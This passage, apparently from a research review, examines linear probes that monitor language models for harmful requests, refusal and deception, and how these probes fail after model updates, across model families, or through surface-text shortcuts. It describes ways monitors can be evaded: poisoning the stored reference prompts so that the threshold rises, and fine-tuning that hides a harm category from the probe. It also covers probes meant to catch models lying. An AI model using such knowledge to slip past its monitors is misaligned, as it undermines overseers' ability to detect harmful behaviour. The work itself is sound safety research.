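An average also depends on which tokens it includes. Template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in the high-stakes training data, and Bajwa and Poesio excluded them because they diluted the signal. For refusal, however, template tokens may be the most informative, so two studies that both report "mean pooling" may be averaging over very different tokens.

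### Padding and batching

Software usually processes several prompts at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If the padding comes at the end, position −1 of a short prompt is a padding token, and a script that always reads position −1 collects the wrong activation. Padding at the start avoids this. The software still has to exclude the padding from attention and number the real tokens correctly, and even then rounding can make the activations differ slightly from those obtained by running the prompt alone.

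In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, refusal directions computed from batched prompts and from prompts processed one at a time have a cosine similarity above 0.95 at nearly every layer, with a small dip around layers 7 to 10. Removing the direction computed from single prompts makes the model comply slightly but consistently more often than removing the batched one. Matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, instead of an unrelated one, has a similarly small effect.

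These differences are much smaller than those between prompt and answer positions in Qwen2.5-7B, but even a small difference could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Researchers can catch a padding error before it affects the results by processing a few prompts of different lengths both ways and printing the token at the chosen position each time.

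## Using a probe on a model it was not trained on

Fitting a new probe for every release takes time and labelled prompts, so a developer may prefer to keep using an existing probe when the model changes. The old checkpoint is the reference model and the new one is the target. If the probe does worse on the target, the developer may need to fit a new probe or only change the threshold, depending on the cause.

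### Three causes of failure

Training may have removed the information the probe used, or at least made it unreadable to a linear probe at that layer and token. The information may instead lie along another direction, as in the rotated toy model, where refitting restored the probe's accuracy. Or the probe may still rank prompts correctly, but with scores that have shifted overall, so the old threshold flags too many or too few prompts.

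Two tests distinguish these cases. The first refits the probe on labelled activations from the new checkpoint, using the same prompts, layer and token position, and compares AUROCs on held-out prompts. The second keeps the original probe and resets its threshold using the scores of harmless prompts on the new checkpoint.

| Cause | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC | Effect of resetting the threshold |
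|---|---|---|---|
| Information gone | Falls | Also falls | Corrects false alarms but not the lost detection |
| Direction moved | Falls | Recovers | Corrects false alarms but not the lost detection |
| Threshold wrong | Holds | About the same | Corrects false alarms, with detection near its old level |

The causes can occur together. If $A$ is the probe's AUROC or accuracy, the loss splits into a part that refitting recovers and a part that it does not:

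$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{frozen}} = (A_{\text{refit}} - A_{\text{frozen}}) + (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{refit}})$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ is the original probe's score on the old checkpoint, and the other two are scores on the new one.

A refitted probe may regain accuracy by learning a different cue, so the recovery does not prove that the old information survived. For example, if fine-tuning taught the model to refuse, a refitted probe for harmful requests might detect the upcoming refusal. If the refitted probe still does badly, the result is also inconclusive, since the probe may have had too few training examples or the information may no longer be linearly encoded.

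### Fine-tuning and quantization

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often frozen probes fail after routine updates to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and a property Duan calls refusal-compliance.

The twelve updates were mainly quantization and LoRA fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices whose output is added to theirs. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and random seed.

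| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

AUROC understates the practical loss. For the harmfulness probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024 over all updates, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

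AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57.1% of the tests for personal information, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. Duan infers from the last figure that retraining a behaviour need not damage the probe that monitors it. But the refusal-compliance labels come from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with similarly worded safe ones, so they record whether a request is safe, not whether the model refuses it.

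In most cases the direction seems to have moved. Duan refitted the probe in 42 of the combinations and regained a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair without labels, which involved running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although regaining half of the lost AUROC, or reaching 0.70, was enough to count. The probes for personal information far exceeded that standard, returning to between 0.853 and 0.861 from an original 0.855. Because the map is fitted without labels, this recovery is less likely than the recovery from refitting to come from a newly learned cue.

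Duan also concludes that QLoRA is riskier than LoRA, but the comparison is uneven because the QLoRA runs used only safety data, while the LoRA figures also include general and privacy training. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the same refusal data for both methods and found no consistent difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, probe AUROC fell by 8.1 points with LoRA and 4.8 with QLoRA when they used 256 examples, and by 5.1 and 5.8 points when they used 512. They also found that 4-bit quantization alone lowered probe AUROC on Qwen2.5-3B by an average of 3.6 points, mostly because of a drop at one layer.

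### When refitting recovers half the loss

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked a probe's accuracy while a version of OLMo-3-7B learned to write code by reinforcement learning. Their prompts list several names, each with a task, then add distracting text and ask for one name's task. The probe reads the last token of the question to identify that task. The figures are accuracies (the share of questions for which the probe's first choice is right), not AUROCs, and they do not measure a safety property.

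The accuracy of a probe trained on the starting checkpoint fell from 0.864 on that checkpoint to 0.714 on the last one, declining at every checkpoint sampled. A probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792, so refitting recovered 52% of the lost accuracy.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison does not separate information that moved from information that disappeared, so it does not show that half moved and half disappeared. In another measurement on the same run, the refitted probe's accuracy showed no trend, although the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The frozen probe clearly became outdated, but it is uncertain whether the model lost any information.

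### Thresholds that fail while AUROC holds

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those for harmful prompts have mean 2 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones. If updating the model adds 1.3 to every score, AUROC stays at 0.92, but the threshold now flags 15% of harmless prompts and 83% of harmful ones.

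In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold for 1% false alarms on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied it to the instruct version. The false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC barely changed.

They ran 18 such tests on 16 public updates. False alarms at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of these updates, because they require AUROC to fall by 0.05 or end below 0.70. The table shows five of the tests.

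| Update | False alarm rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
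| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The multipliers are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, which is why the first is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01. The fourth update is the most worrying for safety, because the probe detected half as many harmful prompts as before even though its AUROC fell by only 0.004.

CKA is no better at predicting probe errors. For the two Llama base models, it was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet false alarms tripled. CKA ignores any shift shared by all prompts, but such a shift can push harmless prompts over a threshold.

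However, a shared shift in the scores seldom fully explained the change in the false alarm rate. Across layers, the rate had clearly changed in 120 tests. The change in the average score alone predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 of them. Including the change in the scores' spread increased that number to 103.

A developer who has kept the harmless prompts that set the original threshold can easily use them to check the threshold on the new model and reset it. Counting how many of these prompts crossed the old threshold on the new model detected 93.6% of the failures across 156 layer tests, while a rule based on AUROC detected 1.9%. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, but a reset does not always restore the detection of harmful prompts. On the instruct version of Mistral-7B, the probe caught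 35.1% of them after the reset, compared with 39.6% on the base model.

The stored prompts must also be protected from tampering. With a 1% target, at most ten of 1,000 reference prompts may score above the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten of them with very high-scoring harmful prompts, those ten fill the limit, and the threshold rises above the scores of all the remaining harmless prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, this attack left the probe catching less than 2% of harmful prompts.

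Testing a probe only on harmless prompts can also miss failures. Shire and Kim trained model updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. In three of five runs for one of the three categories, detection fell by at least 10 points, but checks of overall AUROC and false alarms did not flag the drop. Tests on labelled harmful prompts from each category caught all three failures.

Duan's label-free map does not reliably correct the threshold either. In nine tests, most of them base-to-instruct, one way of fitting the map left the false alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 every time. A map restricted to rotations and reflections did so in six of the nine.

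Duan found large falls in AUROC, while Shire and Kim found almost none. The choice of layer and token may explain part of the difference. Duan pooled six fixed layers and read the last prompt token, whereas Shire and Kim chose the best layer on the old model and averaged over tokens. At other layers, their AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. When they used the last template token for the first OLMo-2 update, AUROC fell by 0.048 instead of rising by 0.003, but they also chose the layer again for that test. The two studies also differ in models, data and amount of training, and Shire and Kim do not explain the disagreement.

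### Base model or deployed model

A developer who expects many updates might train a probe once, on the base model, and use it on every descendant. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Each had two successors, its developer's chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

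Tsatsos trained the probes to separate unsafe from safe requests in XSTest. In the successor models, the mean-difference direction between these requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. It changed by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

If this rotation were the only change, the frozen probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between the two groups' average scores, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but it kept 88% to 98%. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation is not specific to safety.

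These results support reusing the probe's ranking but not its threshold. Shire and Kim point out that, at the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flag more harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the distilled models than on the base models. Tsatsos also excluded models trained by reinforcement learning alone, because the available ones barely differed from their base models. The cosine similarity between the two models' activations was at least 0.9998 for every prompt, so a probe trained on the base model would almost certainly have worked on the new one.

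*The base case*, an anonymous study from October 2026, compares probes trained on different checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and concludes that those trained on the base model best withstand later training. But like Shire and Kim, it also finds that thresholds drift while rankings hold. It finds that thresholds drift more after updates to the base model than after updates to an already post-trained model. A sensible compromise is to train the probe on the base model and set its threshold separately on each deployed model.

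A probe trained on a base model can work on the chat model only if the base model already has the property being probed. In Du and colleagues' tests, truthfulness probes transferred from base to instruct models but refusal probes did not. *Base LLMs refuse too* finds that the effect of chat training on refusal varies by model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, it strengthens a refusal mechanism that the base model already has, while in LLaMA 1 7B it seems to add different ones. A probe for harmful content in the request is therefore a better candidate for base-model training than a probe for refusal. Laubrock's results suggest that a probe that reads the text itself is also a better candidate than one that reads the token just before the answer.

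For a single deployed model with enough labelled prompts, training the probe on that model avoids the problem. For a series of releases, another option is to train the probe on the first fine-tuned checkpoint. Shire and Kim describe a study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. A probe trained after that stage should be exposed to less change in the model.

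### Describing activations by their angles to anchors

Models from different families share no coordinates, so a frozen probe needs a common description of their activations. Relative representations provide one. The researcher chooses $k$ fixed inputs, called anchors, runs them through each model, and describes every other activation by its similarity to the anchors' activations:

$$r(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big]$$

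Bakker and Louizos use the angle between the vectors as $s$. Suppose an activation is $(1, 1)$ and two anchors have the activations $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The angles are 45 and 90 degrees, so the new description is $(45, 90)$. Rotating the whole model leaves these angles unchanged, and a model with thousands of entries per vector would also produce two numbers, one per anchor. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on another's. But angles, like raw cosines, are distorted when all activations have a large vector in common.

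To avoid matching layers between models, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles. This removes the need to choose a layer, but the layers don't count equally. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so a layer whose activations have ten times the norm of another's gets a hundred times the weight.

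The probes were trained to predict whether a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, would judge a model's answer unsafe. In the table, "transferred" means the probe was trained on another model. The first three numeric columns are averages over six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the last three are for models from other families.

| Prompts | Own probe, ordinary | Own probe, anchors | Transferred | To OLMo-3-7B | To Gemma-3-12B | To GPT-OSS-20B |
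|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| ToxicChat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |

Describing activations by anchors reduced performance only slightly within a model. Transfer among the six models worked fairly well, but it was much weaker for Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails figures for the three newer models are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their answers were unsafe. If the test used the usual 200 prompts, that is between 2 and 10 unsafe answers per model.

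Transfer failed more clearly on a mathematics task. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. The information was present in GPT-OSS, so the low transfer score is not evidence about whether the model represents correctness.

Anchors can also make a probe more fragile when one model is updated. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 256 refusal examples. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points.

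| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −9.7 | −6.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8.1 | −13.0 | −0.3 |

On the 7B model, single-layer anchors did worse than ordinary probes in all four fine-tuning settings, but joining six layers nearly eliminated the loss. The benefit may therefore come largely from using several layers. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary probe on the same six layers, also joined.

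### The anchors as a new reference

Using anchors replaces one choice of reference with another, because the anchor texts determine which differences between activations the probe can detect. The probe cannot distinguish two activations that make the same angles with every anchor, even if they differ in a way that matters for safety.

The number of anchors also affects how well a probe transfers. In one test, a small nonlinear probe predicted a model's own verdict on the safety of its BeaverTails answer. Going from 300 to 600 anchors lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.890 to 0.734. When the probe instead predicted the correct verdict, the same change raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.881.

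After an update, a researcher also has to decide whether to keep the old model's anchor activations or recompute them on the new model. Recomputing them reduced the loss from 13.0 points to 6.7 for Qwen2.5-7B with one layer. For Qwen2.5-3B with six layers and 512 training examples, recomputing the anchors increased the loss from 3.6 points to 6.5. Even replacing angles with their cosines raised the loss for Qwen2.5-3B in the table above from 3.3 points to 6.3.

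### A deception signature across families

*Rift* (Nyoma, June 2026) reported that a probe trained on one model family's lies can detect lies in another. Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B on 24 facts, asking about each fact once directly and once with an instruction to play a role in which the true answer was wrong. The probe used cosine similarities to 48 neutral anchor prompts, at a layer 65% of the way through each model.

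Across the six pairs of training and target models, AUROC averaged 0.933 and ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. Nyoma then took lies from two formats, role-play and a bluffing game in which the model has to mislead the user, and trained on one format and tested on the other. When both the format and the model family changed, AUROC still averaged 0.821.

The role-play prompts were longer than the honest prompts, which were direct questions, so a probe could have told them apart by length. Nyoma therefore added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer between Phi-3 and the other models failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, an almost complete reversal. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma could not tell whether the original result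 had depended on length or the filler had made the test unreliable.

Even the pairs that held up do not establish a signature of deception. When the prompts are matched for length, still only one of the two sets contains an instruction to say something false, and both formats include such an instruction. A probe that detects the instruction would do well in all of these tests but could miss a model that lies without being told to.

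Nyoma also standardizes the similarities separately for each model, so the mix of honest and deceptive answers used for this step is another part of the reference. When Shire and Kim restandardized a probe's inputs on traffic that was 99% harmless, instead of an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, false alarms rose to at least 4.7 times the target. A deception monitor in ordinary use would also see mostly honest answers, so its threshold could fail in the same way even if its AUROC carried over between model families.

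## Baselines that show what a score is worth

Nyoma's probe scored well on several pairs of model families, but it may have been detecting the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. A score can be stable across models without being a valid measure of deception, so stability and validity need separate tests.

A harmfulness probe can score well at every model and layer tested, yet miss most harmful requests from a new dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmless prompts in the Alpaca dataset from harmful ones in BeaverTails. They used the first, middle and last layers of three chat models, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was between 94.2% and 99.9% in all nine cases. But the same classifiers recognised only 23.3% to 46.0% of the harmful requests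 in a different dataset, AdvBench. Replacing the chat models with their base versions made little difference to either result.

Testing whether a score is valid requires a baseline for each rival explanation of it. The random band for directions and the shuffled pairings for CKA show what scores chance alone would produce, but they do not rule out shortcuts such as wording or length.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

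A linear probe on vectors with 4,096 entries can separate almost any 2,000 training prompts perfectly, however someone labels them, because it has more adjustable weights than there are prompts. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the property. On held-out prompts, a probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5, and the real probe has to beat many such shuffles. If $k$ of $B$ shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

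$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

so 20 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.048. This formula comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. A single shuffle is not enough. In OLMo-3-7B, harmfulness directions computed from 20 random relabellings had an average AUROC of 0.512, but late in training some individual relabellings scored far above or below that.

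Shuffling the labels breaks their link to wording as well as to harmfulness. A probe that has only learned typical phrases will therefore easily beat the shuffled baseline, and so will one that exploits a flaw in the data. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report two such flaws in their earlier tests. Some prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers corrected the numbering and ran a new study in which no request appeared in both sets.

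*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test of how much a probe can memorise. The probes read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

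A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, and the gap between them, its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Which layer looks best can also depend on whether layers are compared by accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

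Harmful prompts seldom repeat word for word, so a control task for safety needs a feature that recurs, such as a topic or a template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in a written chain of reasoning as that feature. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from the chain will help a model solve a task. Activations from early positions help more often, and the control preserves this pattern by shuffling labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detect more than position.

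A high control score can come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a control task. If word identity is easy to read from a layer, even a simple probe will do well on labels assigned to words at random.

### Classifiers that see only the text

To test for wording directly, one can train a classifier on the text alone. The usual choice counts the words in each prompt, gives rarer words more weight and applies logistic regression. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score from such simple features the floor, and the best score that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The probe's result is then the share of the distance between them that it covers:

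$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to published probes, including some that predict whether a statement is true. Truth probes trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations had an accuracy of 0.97. A text-only classifier scored 0.49, so with a ceiling of 1, $U = 0.48/0.51 \approx 0.94$. Within the number datasets, however, the text-only classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe could improve on it by at most 0.03.

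The table compares text-only classifiers with probes. The first three rows give AUROCs and the last two accuracies.

| Task | Study | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and safe requests with similar alarming words (XSTest) | Tsatsos | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
| Toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | Tsatsos | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |
| Harmful and harmless requests from a new source | Li and colleagues | 0.607 | 0.873–0.886 |
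| A user's age, gender, education and economic status | Garg | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | Garg | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The probes for user attributes add no clear information beyond the text itself. The role-played conversations in that test were written to reveal the attributes, so the result doesn't show whether the model represents them. The probes in the first and third rows do much better than word counts, but the advantage of the first row's probes shrinks to as little as 0.03 in the second row. At their default threshold, these probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are harmless, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. They seem to respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful.

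A text-only classifier can be an unfairly weak baseline if it is trained on few examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. Tsatsos trained both the text-only classifiers and the probes on at most 450 prompts. The probes could also use what the language model had already learned about words, so part of their advantage might disappear with more labels.

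A text classifier can also be too strong a baseline. A model computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the input does, and a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe. Losing to another large language model would not invalidate a probe, though it might make the probe unnecessary. A simple classifier is a better baseline for testing whether surface features of the text reveal the property.

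Response length is also a surface feature. In one scenario that Li and colleagues tested, which varied the persona in the conversation, length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama. Of the four chat models, only Mistral had a probe that outperformed length, by 2.5 points. One way to exclude a known shortcut is to hold it constant. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict from the prompt whether Llama's response would be unsafe, and it had an AUROC of 0.983. Recognising harmful requests could account for much of that, so they also tested the probe on harmful requests alone, where its AUROC was still 0.973.

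### Test prompts from another source

Testing a probe on a new dataset can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because a cue that works in one collection of prompts may be missing from the next. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last token at the last layer of seven models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources was above 98% in all 14 cases.

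The paper summarises the drop in accuracy on new data as 15 to 99 percentage points, but the drop depended heavily on the type of prompt. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which contains only harmless prompts, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench. The probe for Gemma-3-27B trained on ForbiddenQuestions classified none of the HarmBench requests as harmful.

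Since each test set contains only one class, these figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain them fully, because even one set too high should flag a larger share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones. In 9 of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The probes may have learned to separate questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench, like Alpaca, consist largely of instructions.

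Three further experiments examined what the probes had learned. In the first, word-count classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, mostly above 95%. In the second, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then rephrased these versions to change their structure too. The table shows how often probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench classified each version correctly.

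| Model | Original, harmful | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column is strong evidence that sentence structure matters, since the probes classified about three quarters of the harmless requests as harmful. The last column is weaker evidence because these probes tend to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless, which is the correct label for the rephrased versions. In the third experiment, probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest.

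Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that probes learn superficial patterns when their training datasets differ in style as well as in harmfulness. It does not support their broader conclusion that learning such patterns is inherent to probing. When they asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the models could make the distinction even though the probes had not learned it. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and these probes clearly beat the text-only classifier on types of prompt that were not in their training data.

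### Untrained and early checkpoints

If a probe works before a model has learned anything, its score cannot be evidence of learning. In 2026, researchers traced harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B at layer 15, starting with the model's random initial weights. They computed the directions as the difference in mean activations between harmful BeaverTails prompts in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, and harmless Alpaca prompts. Even with random weights, the directions separated held-out harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9.

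A language model then rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary while keeping their meaning. This lowered the AUROC at early checkpoints to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but for violence and privacy the AUROC stayed near the maximum even with random weights, evidently because the rewriting had left some cues in place. A stricter test used harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless versions with the same structure, made by Wang and colleagues. The untrained model scored near chance on this test, and the AUROC mostly rose with training. Rephrasing the harmless versions as well brought back the high early scores, because the two groups again differed in form.

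A little algebra explains how random weights can produce such scores. An untrained model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a random vector $e_v$. If a prompt of $T$ tokens contains token $v$ a total of $n_v$ times, the average vector and a probe's score for it are

$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v\, e_v, \qquad w \cdot h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v\,(w \cdot e_v)$$

The probe is therefore a word-count classifier that gives each token the weight $w \cdot e_v$. If the vectors have 4,096 entries, training can set these weights freely for up to 4,096 different tokens. Later layers add random transformations, which usually preserve much of this information. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its results on three untrained models, which scored 0.60 to 0.68 in a search for interpretable features. The trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84.

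This explanation also supports an objection to the baseline. A random network carries information about its input, so a probe can correctly detect it there. It would be odd to reject a measurement of a trained model because the same information was present before training.

How much a high untrained baseline matters depends on the claim. Suppose a probe for harmful requests has an AUROC of 0.95 on a trained model and 0.93 on an untrained one. An operator can still use the probe as a filter if it works on new prompts, although counting words might take less compute. But the 0.95 doesn't show that the model learned a concept of harm, because the probe does nearly as well on a model that has learned nothing. The trained model may still have such a concept, but a test that is almost solved before training leaves little room to detect it. The OLMo prompts with matched structure are more informative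 because the untrained model fails on them.

The base model is a better baseline for claims about safety training, because it has learned language but has not had that training. Wang and colleagues tested probes on three base models, and accuracy on familiar data was at least 99.2% for each. The equally high accuracy on the chat models is therefore no evidence that safety training worked.

Comparing probe scores also does not show whether the model uses the information. Directions from the earliest OLMo checkpoints already separated the prompts well, but adding them to the final model's activations often made its answers incoherent and did not reliably control refusals. Directions from later in training changed the refusal rate more predictably.

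### The training prompt of a deception probe

The pair of instructions used to train a deception probe can affect its score more than the layer or the token. Many of these probes, like the baseline probe of Al Zami and colleagues, learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive, each followed by the same factual statements. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes, varying the instruction pair, the statements, the layer and the way of selecting tokens. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

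| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options tested. The Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the result does not show that layers matter little in general. Averaging over several datasets can also hide large effects. For example, the Llama-3.3-70B probe improved on one dataset at layer 40 but got worse on another.

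A probe trained with the usual instructions, to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 on ten deception datasets. The lowest was on a dataset in which models lie under pressure, for example as a company's spokesperson. In one such case, the probe flagged a truthful answer about Boeing's 737 MAX as deceptive. Training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on this dataset to 0.697.

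The average over all ten datasets was 0.689 with the usual instructions and 0.721 with the best single alternative. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose them using the test data. When they chose on one half of a dataset and tested on the other, the chosen probe ranked first among 16 only 45% of the time. Chance would give 6%, so matching the instructions to the type of deception probably does help.

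Comparing models with a single probe recipe is risky because the ranking can depend on the instructions used to train the probe. Suppose probes on model A reach an AUROC of 0.60 with the usual instructions and 0.80 with instructions about concealment, while probes on model B reach 0.70 and 0.72. Deception looks easier to detect in B with the first recipe and in A with the second. The two models may simply react differently to the word "deceptive". It would be fairer to train probes with several pairs of instructions on each model and check whether the ranking stays the same. If each model writes its own lies, each also needs its own text-only baseline, because one model's lies may be easier to recognise from their wording.

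## Which checks each kind of claim needs

Using a probe to rank two models requires more evidence than using it to describe one, and calling a model aligned requires even more. Suppose a developer concludes that a model is aligned because a score from its activations suggests that it recognises and refuses harmful requests. That conclusion depends on five premises.

| Premise | Check |
|---|---|
| The score tracks the property in the reference model | Test it on cases with a known answer, beside simple baselines |
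| The target model is comparable with the reference | Try the borrowed direction or probe beside the target's own |
| The result does not depend on one setting | Repeat it with other references, layers, token positions and prompts |
| The property drives behaviour | Change the activations and see whether the answers change, with random changes as a control |
| It does so outside the test | Try new prompts, attacks that adapt to the model, and further training |

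The argument needs all five premises. If each had a 90% chance of holding given the ones above it, the chance of all five holding would be $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If a premise failed, the model might still be aligned, but the score would no longer be a good reason to think so.

### Cases with a known answer

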